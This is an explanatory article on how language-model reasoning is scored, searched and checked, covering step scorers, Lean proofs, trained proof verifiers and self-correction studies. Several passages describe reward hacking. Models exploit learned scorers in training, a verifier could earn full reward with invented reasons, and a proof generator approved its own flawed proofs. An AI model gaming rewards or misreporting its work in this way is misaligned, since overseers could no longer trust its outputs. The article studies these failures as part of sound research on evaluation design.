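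Yang and colleagues argue that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. A chess program can check a claim about a position regardless of its wording, while a learned scorer may respond to the wording. Training is also much more likely than ordinary use to expose such weaknesses, because the model writes millions of solutions and learns to repeat whatever scored well. A process reward model that reliably ranks finished solutions can therefore still be a poor source of training rewards.

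## Separate evaluators at work during reasoning

A step scorer that a model would learn to exploit during training can still be useful after training, because the model's weights no longer change in response to the scores. But a system that generates hundreds of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores will still keep some that the scorer has overrated. The harm depends largely on whether the system can reverse a decision.

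### Searching with step scores

The number game 24 shows how step scores can guide a search. The player has to make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. A step combines two of the numbers and puts the result in their place. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, a model might propose three first steps, and a scorer might give them these invented scores:

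| First step | Numbers left | Score | Can it lead to 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 1, 3, 24 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 − 1 = 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 0.75, 1, 6 | 0.1 | Yes |

The first step looks excellent because it makes 24 immediately, but the remaining 1 and 3 can't be used in a way that still finishes on 24. The last step leads to the only solution (1 − 0.75 = 0.25, then 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24), although it looks like a mistake.

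A beam search that keeps only the two best steps at each level drops the division and can't succeed after that. A search that can backtrack may try 4 × 6, find that everything after it scores badly, return to the start and eventually try the division. Checking whether the final number is 24 is easy, but scoring an unfinished attempt is hard because the score is a forecast.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues used this game in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023). GPT-4 proposed steps and, in separate requests, judged how likely each position was to lead to 24. By keeping the five best positions at each level, the system solved 74% of 100 hard games, while a single chain of thought solved 4%. Part of the gain came from making more attempts, since in 49% of the games at least one of 100 separate chains was right. The evaluator was the same network with a different prompt. Ordinary text branches far more than this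 game, which was one reason DeepSeek's tree search failed.

### How small scoring errors add up

The scorer in the example made a large mistake. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) showed that small mistakes can also ruin a long search.

In the simplest example, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The true value of an unfinished string without a c is (2/3)^m, where *m* is the number of letters left. If the system chooses each letter in proportion to the true values, it never writes a c, and it writes a and b equally often.

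If the scorer overrates every string that ends in a by 10%, the chance of choosing a rises from 50% to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. Nobody would notice this in a string of ten letters. In a string of 10,000, the system writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many, so its output is easy to distinguish from a fair sample of correct strings. The strings are all still correct, so the bias reduces only their variety here. It would also lead to fewer correct answers if most solutions required the letter that the scorer underrates.

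A scorer can also be accurate but late. In a second example, the score of a text reflects everything except its last step, so it can't help choose the next step, and a search that only moves forward does no better than the model alone. One step later, the score shows whether the previous choice was good, but a system can use that information only if it can undo the choice.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm, VGB, that sometimes erases its last step. From any unfinished text, it picks its next move at random, in proportion to these weights:

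moving on to a given next step: (probability that the model proposes it) × (score of the longer text)

going back one step: (score of the current text)

If the scorer overrates a text by 10%, the weights for entering that text and for backing out of it both rise by 10%. Over many moves the two effects cancel, so the error doesn't carry over into everything written afterwards.

If the model proposes the three first steps in the game of 24 equally often, VGB starts with 4 × 6 four times out of seven. If the positions after 4 × 6 score 0.05 on average, VGB returns to the start on its next move with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. Each time it leaves the start, it has a 1 in 14 chance of trying the division.

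The main theorem assumes that every score is within a constant factor of the true value and that the check on finished texts is exact. Then VGB can generate finished texts whose distribution is as close to the correct one as desired, whatever their length. The earlier calculation, in which an evaluator of fixed quality only postponed failure, didn't let the model reconsider a step the evaluator had accepted.

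VGB requires more computation. The number of moves it needs to finish a text grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, or with the square in an improved version. That is still far less computation than checking only at the end. A model that writes random 100-letter strings using only a, b and c would need about 4 × 10^17 attempts to produce one without a c.

The constant-factor condition is demanding because every dead end must score zero. The scorer in the game of 24 violates it by giving 0.8 to a hopeless position. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved a weaker guarantee for scorers that are accurate only on average, but the number of moves then grows with the fifth power of the length. Their experiments used short texts, such as strings of balanced brackets and test cases for a Python function. VGB generally produced a more representative range of correct texts than a search that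 only moved forward, but it usually required more computation. Proofs are much longer and can go wrong in far more ways, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well the method would work on them.

### Revising a set of solutions

PRISM, a search method from 2026, uses step scores to improve finished solutions. It starts with ten solutions to a problem and revises them over five rounds. In each round, a language model comments on every step of every solution, and a fixed rule turns the comments into one score per solution. If a few solutions have most of the total score, the system makes extra copies of them and drops weaker ones. The model then rewrites each solution with the comments in view. The system accepts a rewrite with probability

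min(1, (new score / old score)^1.25)

The search always accepts a rewrite that improves the score, and it accepts one that halves the score 42% of the time. Accepting some apparently worse rewrites keeps the search from settling too early on whatever the scorer rates highly. A cap on the number of copies of any one solution serves the same purpose. Without the cap, one solution would have replaced all the others in 13% to 32% of cases, depending on the test.

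PRISM was tested with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on problems from two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT) and 120 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the estimated cost of running all three tests.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 | $0.08 |
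| Majority vote among ten | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | $0.87 |
| Vote weighted by step scores, no revision | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | $1.01 |
| Repeated merging of solutions, no step scores | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | $4.03 |
| PRISM, vote weighted by step scores | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | $6.76 |
| One solution from gpt-oss-120b | 77.8 | 68.9 | 69.7 | $0.20 |

Step scores made almost no difference when PRISM used them only to choose among the first ten solutions. They were more useful for deciding which revisions to keep. But a rival method that repeatedly merged solutions without step scores did about as well. PRISM beat it by less than one question out of 30 on AIME and did slightly worse on HMMT.

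The scores were a weak guide to whether a revision helped. The number of accepted rewrites had a correlation with improvement of only about 0.15 on AIME, 0.17 on GPQA and 0.02 on HMMT. But when few of the original ten solutions were right, PRISM clearly outperformed methods that push solutions toward the majority answer, because a good minority solution could be kept for its score.

As in *Tree of Thoughts*, the evaluator in these tests was the same model with a different prompt. In further experiments with Qwen3 models, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator improved more when the evaluator had 14 or 30 billion parameters. A stronger evaluator can help a weak reasoner, but it may be cheaper to have the stronger model solve the problem itself. The larger gpt-oss model came within two points of PRISM on GPQA at about a thirtieth of the cost.

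### An evaluator that produces the answer

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed an architecture with a built-in evaluator. An actor suggests a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The system then adjusts the actions to make the predicted cost as low as it can. This is close to Byrnes's picture of the brain, except that LeCun's system can improve a plan gradually instead of only keeping or dropping it.

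LeCun bases his proposal on energy-based models. Such a model takes a question *x* and a possible answer *y* and computes a number, the energy E(x, y), which is low when the two fit together. To answer a question, the system searches for the *y* with the lowest energy. LeCun argues that this lets it work longer on hard questions, whereas an ordinary language model uses about the same amount of computation for every token. The approach also benefits because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one.

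Alexi Gladstone and colleagues applied the idea to language in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025). Their network reads the text so far together with a guess about the next token, in the form of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It returns the energy of that guess. The first guess is random, and the system improves it by repeating one operation:

new guess = old guess − α × (slope of the energy at the old guess)

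The slope shows which changes to the guess would raise the energy, so the system moves the guess the opposite way, and α sets the size of the move. The system can repeat this step more times for a difficult token, or start from several guesses and keep the one with the lowest energy. The same network both generates and evaluates the guesses, because they come entirely from lowering the energy it assigns.

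In small-scale tests, these models improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers as the researchers increased data, model size or computation. Extra computation at run time also improved their predictions. But the largest had about 800 million parameters, so the results don't show whether the advantage would hold at the size of leading models.

The design also only partly addresses LeCun's own objection to language models. The text version fixes each token before moving on to the next, so errors can still accumulate, though perhaps at a lower rate. Its energy measures how well a token fits the preceding text, and a common misconception may fit very well.

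### What a proof assistant guarantees

All the evaluators described so far can accept a false step. Lean, the proof assistant, avoids this with a small program called the kernel, which checks each formal inference against the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, provided the kernel has no relevant bug and the author hasn't added an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so an extra one is easy to find.

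Lean catches every bad formal step. It also rejects many steps that a mathematician would accept, because they leave out details that a human reader fills in. A rejection may therefore mean that the idea is wrong or only that the formal version is incomplete.

Lean can check individual steps during a search as well as the finished proof. Given one command, known as a tactic, Lean either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved. This gives immediate feedback on whether a step is valid, but not on whether it is useful. For example, Lean would accept multiplying both sides of the quadratic equation by 4, and then by 4 again.

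A system that searches with Lean therefore needs another way to judge which unfinished proofs are promising. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a neural network that proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Lean checks each tactic, and a tree search uses the estimates to decide which unfinished proof to continue. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and AlphaProof searched for up to three days on a problem.

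The translation matters because Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's usual mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers also gives zero. Someone who forgets these conventions may state a different theorem from the one on paper. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, makes the general point that people still have to check what the formal statement of a machine-checked proof means.

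### Training a model to judge written proofs

Most mathematicians and most language models write proofs in ordinary language. An evaluator has to judge whether such a proof is sound and complete, usually without an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this and used it to train a better proof-writing model.

Training for the verifier began with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of machine-written attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier listed the problems in each proof and predicted the grade. It received a reward of 1 minus the difference between its predicted grade and the human one.

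Under that reward, a verifier grading a proof that deserved a 0 could earn full marks by predicting 0 and inventing a reason. The researchers therefore trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. However, the meta-verifier also assigned these quality scores, so some of the rise could reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly.

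The next step was to train the proof generator. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed the reward to discourage this:

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The verifier supplies the grade. The self-assessment's score is a measure of how closely the generator's own grade matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the generator's reasons. A response in the wrong format scores zero.

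A generator that submits a worthless proof scores 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing problems before it submits the proof.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of a flaw, the proof got the corresponding low grade. If it confirmed none, the proof got a 1. This procedure works because confirming a reported mistake is easier than finding one. It replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its grades agreed well with expert judgment.

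### Sixty-four readings of each proof

For the hardest problems, the finished system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average grades and chose eight reviews of each, preferring those that reported problems. It wrote a separate revised proof in response to each review, producing 512 new proofs per round. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

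Repeated checking can make up for a weak verifier. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 independent readings have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But false alarms add up too. If each reading wrongly rejects a good proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. And if the verifier can't detect a particular mistake, repeating the check doesn't help, just as correlated votes limited the method that solved the million-move puzzle.

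With this procedure, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the system's evaluation of its own work. The proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the unsolved ones the system had usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

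This is good evidence that a learned verifier can guide a search for written proofs, but weaker evidence that the verifier must be a separate component. Shao and colleagues needed separate evaluators in training, but in the final search one model both wrote and reviewed the proofs. The contest results also don't show how much of the performance came from the reviews and how much from writing thousands of proofs, because the researchers didn't enter a version that searched equally hard without the reviews.

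### Finding the first wrong step

Where a proof goes wrong determines how much of it a search should keep. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well mistakes can be located in harder material than the earlier ProcessBench used. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar contests. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The last rule is stricter than local validity, but it doesn't change which step is the first wrong one.

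Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but errors built up, and only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 evaluators. The scores below, out of 100, combine accuracy on correct and flawed solutions in a way that penalizes poor accuracy on either.

| Evaluator | Finding the first wrong step | Judging whether the whole solution is correct |
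|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 33.6 |

All of these models were much better at recognizing that a solution was flawed than at locating the flaw. Recognizing that a solution is flawed may be enough for choosing among finished proofs, but a search that cuts off a proof at the supposed mistake will often do so in the wrong place.

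Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best-scoring process reward model in the test, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench. The drop shows that skill at checking ordinary contest answers carries over poorly to difficult proofs.

Weak evaluators failed mainly by approving almost everything. GPT-4.1's results for single steps imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula, an evaluator with these rates would reduce an error rate of 1% per step to only about 0.9%. All the evaluators date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do considerably better, but the mistakes in the proofs they write are also harder to find.

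*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025) compares two ways of using reasoning models to find the first mistake in a solution on ProcessBench. In one, the model read the whole solution eight times and the system took a majority vote. In the other, the model judged each step in a separate request. Since the solutions averaged 7.6 steps, the two methods used about the same amount of compute.

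| Evaluator | One reading of the whole | Eight readings of the whole | Each step separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |

Most of the improvement for the two larger models came from spending more computation on checking, regardless of how that computation was divided. Judging each step separately added another one to four points. But on the grade-school problems, it did worse for both larger models than reading the whole solution eight times. Judging steps separately seems to help most when the steps are hard.

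The same researchers found that better checking can make up for generating far fewer solutions. With the same computing budget, their evaluators choosing among eight solutions outperformed standard reward models choosing among 64 by about four to seven percentage points.

### How the checkers worked in the 2026 results

AI systems have since solved research problems that had no answer key. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a central assumption in the theory of computation. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, any method needs time growing like 2^(cn), for some fixed *c* above zero.

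Anthropic's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so no such *c* exists. According to the abstract of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the algorithm also counts all the solutions. OpenAI's model found one that does the same. Both companies checked a formal proof in Lean.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the formal statement behind OpenAI's proof. He found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, so Lean certified the refutation but not the strongest theorem in the paper. Certification also does not show that an algorithm is useful. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables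 and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, from the company's paper, that AI models wrote the formal proof in Lean and other copies of the same models reviewed it. Anthropic also had AI models compare the Lean proof with the printed one. Because Lean checked the inferences, a blind spot shared by the models could not have let a false step through. It could still have affected the comparison with the printed proof, which no program with fixed rules performed.

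Lean's role in certifying the proofs is clear, but its role in finding them isn't. Anthropic's abstract credits an internal research model with the discovery and says the result has been formalized in Lean, but doesn't indicate whether the model used Lean during the search. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts on ETH and two other problems as raw research data. OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to work through them. This evaluation came after the manuscripts were produced, so it doesn't show whether any checker guided the search. The refutation therefore can't yet count as evidence for or against the need for a formal evaluator of each step.

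Anthropic disclosed more about an earlier result. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are copies of itself, and found a new lower bound related to the problem.

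The search included checking from the start of the second attempt. Anthropic reports that the subagents ran thousands of numerical tests against known zeros and refereed one another's work. Numerical tests can disprove a conjecture within seconds but can't prove one. According to Anthropic, after Claude found the bound, it had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the result. These extensive checks applied to ideas and finished arguments, and the procedure didn't require a verdict on every step.

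An earlier OpenAI result apparently needed an even simpler system. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in the plane. OpenAI states that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system built to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the finished proof. If no separate evaluator steered the model, either its steps were reliable enough without one or it caught its own mistakes as it wrote.

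## Whether models find and correct their own mistakes

A model with no separate evaluator can still catch its own mistakes by rereading what it has written. It has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake, and repair it, and a model can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a model has incorrectly factored x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0 and answered 6. It can notice the error by putting 6 back into the equation, which gives 12 instead of 0. To locate the mistake, it has to go back through its lines and find the bad factoring. To repair it, it has to factor the equation correctly, which it has already failed to do once.

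### A second look without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again with the review available. The models had only their own text to work from, without tools, an answer key or outside criticism.

The models became less accurate after reviewing their own answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Over two rounds, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 36.5%.

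Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains, but only by using the correct answer to decide when to stop. GPT-4's accuracy then rose to 97.5%. Under that rule the model reviews only wrong answers, so it can't spoil a right one and doesn't have to notice its own mistakes.

Simple arithmetic shows why noticing matters so much. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *b* the share of right answers that the review spoils, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

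accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers a review can make wrong before it lowers accuracy. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, a review that corrects half of the wrong answers still lowers accuracy if it makes more than 2.4% of the right ones wrong. At a starting accuracy of 50%, the same review would have to make more than half of the right answers wrong to lower accuracy.

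The wording of the prompt also made a difference. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round when it was told to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when it was asked to verify its answer and explain. Some of the drop therefore probably came from telling the model to look for problems, but none of the prompts raised its accuracy.

Letting several copies of a model criticize one another didn't solve the problem either. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, were less accurate (83.0%) than a majority vote among nine separate responses (88.2%).

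### The abilities measured separately

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to measure these abilities separately, using three older models and 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Each model received its own wrong solutions. In one test, it only had to say whether the solution was correct. In another, it had to check the solution and fix it. In a third, it had to fix the solution using its own hint about where the mistake was.

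| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5 found most of its mistakes but could correct only about a quarter of them. Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many mistakes as it had found, probably because it solved the problem again from the start when asked to fix a solution.

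Li draws two further conclusions that the data don't support well. Li concludes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight mistakes with hints and five without. Li also concludes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their mistakes because those mistakes are "deeper". DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, made only 30 mistakes, and the uncertainty range for its repair rate includes the rates of both weaker models. The test also included no correct solutions, so GPT-3.5's high score for noticing mistakes could partly reflect a tendency to label every solution wrong.

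*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models could locate their own mistakes when they wrote their reasoning as a series of separate thoughts. Self-correction then fixed more answers than it made wrong, unlike in Huang's tests. But the models got worse at recognizing correct answers with each round. One likely reason is that a model stops checking an answer once it accepts it, so the correct answers left in later rounds are ones it has already misjudged.

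Models can fail to correct their mistakes even when the feedback is good. In *ReFlect* (2026), two 70-billion-parameter models corrected a wrong answer in only 5% to 16% of attempts. The rate stayed in that range whether the feedback was written criticism, a list of broken rules or the output of a program.

### The case for an outside verifier

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. A plan here is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal, such as loading a package, driving to London and unloading it. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal.

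Many people expected models to be better at checking solutions than at finding them, since checking usually takes less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that this difference in computation is irrelevant if a model mostly retrieves text that resembles its training data. They proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which a model suggests plans and outside programs accept or reject them.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this view on GPT-4 with three tasks: the game of 24; graph coloring, where linked points must get different colors; and Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. They also gave Blocksworld in a "mystery" version with the meaningful names replaced. The model could try again up to 15 times, and either GPT-4 itself or an exact program judged each attempt. The table shows the percentage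 of 100 problems solved.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program says right or wrong | Program names the first error | Program judges, model gets no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4's main fault as a judge of graph colorings was rejecting nearly all of them, including 113 of 118 correct ones. As a result, the system discarded correct colorings and ended with incorrect ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of correct plans, and its judgment helped.

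The last column shows the results of asking the same question repeatedly, without mentioning earlier failures, until the program accepted an answer. On most of the tasks, this worked about as well as giving feedback. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the criticism hardly matters and that the gains come from making many guesses and checking them reliably. Blocksworld is an exception, which they discuss only briefly. Naming the first error there raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% for just saying "wrong", so GPT-4 could make good use of being told where its mistake was in a familiar setting.

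The claim about planning no longer holds. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) already called OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, a "quantum improvement", though it was far from solving everything in their benchmark. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) described such models as better but still fallible generators and continued to recommend an exact verifier.

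In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) then gave newer models 360 freshly made planning tasks and no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Several of the valid plans were more than 200 steps long.

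A program checked every plan in this experiment, but only to score it, and the models were never given the results. Models therefore no longer need an outside verifier to plan well, though only a verifier can guarantee that a plan is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks and did much worse than the conventional planners in some domains. In one about directing rovers, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 34.

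### Habits that training can strengthen

Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct text. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought provides something like those corrections, because a chain that goes wrong, recovers and reaches the right answer earns the full reward.

During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" more often when it reconsidered its work, although no reward depended on checking. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a well-known example, a problem about the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation.

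The fourth-degree equation is correct, though awkward to solve. The published example omits some lines, but the ones it includes contain no mistake, and the new attempt starts by squaring both sides again. So the most famous case of a model correcting itself doesn't clearly involve an error. It looks more like starting over because the calculation was getting messy.

Not every model learns to check in this way. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a version of the game of 24 with a changing target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar low level and got identical training, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy while Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%.

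Before any of this training, Qwen already often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, which Gandhi and colleagues call verification and backtracking. Llama rarely did either. To test whether these behaviors explained the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed them, and trained Llama on these solutions before the reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

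Llama improved just as much when the experiment was repeated using only examples that ended in a wrong answer. When the examples contained an empty chain of thought, or meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples, its score stayed at about 30% to 35%. So neither extra length nor seeing correct solutions explains the improvement. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that appears in a successful attempt, so the most likely explanation is that the examples taught Llama to make checks at all, and the answer reward then taught it which checks were worth making.

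Countdown answers are unusually easy to check, because anyone can work out whether an expression equals 32. A model checking a line of a proof has no such test, so the habit of checking alone may help less there. But further training on ordinary mathematical web pages, rewritten or selected to contain more of these habits, also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, which suggests that models don't have to learn the habits from the game itself.

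### Mistakes in a model's own text

A model may be able to recognize a mistake and still let it stand because the mistake is its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting identical errors in two places. In one version the user's message contained the error, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same words appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

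1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the planted errors without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With thinking mode on, it recovered from 89.4%. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

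Tsui traces the difference to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning sets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example contained 30 such words in one large set written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These results fit the finding by Sinha and colleagues that ordinary models make more errors after seeing errors in their own history, but thinking models don't. They fit less well with *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), in which Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in chains of thought and found robust self-correction even in models without training for long reasoning. The size of the gap probably depends on the kind of error and where it appears. Both groups agree that reasoning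 training strengthens an ability that was already there.

Planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones, because the model might never have made them. Tsui therefore took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Using a second copy of the same model to check the work, as several systems in the previous section do, therefore removes the blind spot but still leaves most of these mistakes uncaught.

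### How often a recheck changes anything

Reasoning models check their work a great deal, but most of the checks have no visible effect. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They counted everything after the first possible answer in each chain of thought as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

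These figures make checking look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, even a perfect checker will confirm it in 80% of cases. A gain of 2.5 points would then mean that the model had corrected an eighth of its wrong answers, net of any right answers it made wrong.

The change is also positive, whereas the change in Huang's experiment was negative. This may be partly because harder problems leave more wrong answers to correct, and because these models kept checking on their own instead of responding to a request for criticism. Huang's result still describes the models tested in that experiment, but it no longer describes reasoning models on mathematics problems with a definite answer. Self-review remains doubtful where success can't be checked quickly. DeepSeek's proof-writing model tended to approve its own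 flawed proofs until Shao and colleagues changed its reward, and *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflect on an open-ended task.

Learning to check may improve a model's first answers more than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on reasoning chains cut off after one to six candidate answers. Training on chains with six candidates raised accuracy by about four points compared with training on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3.

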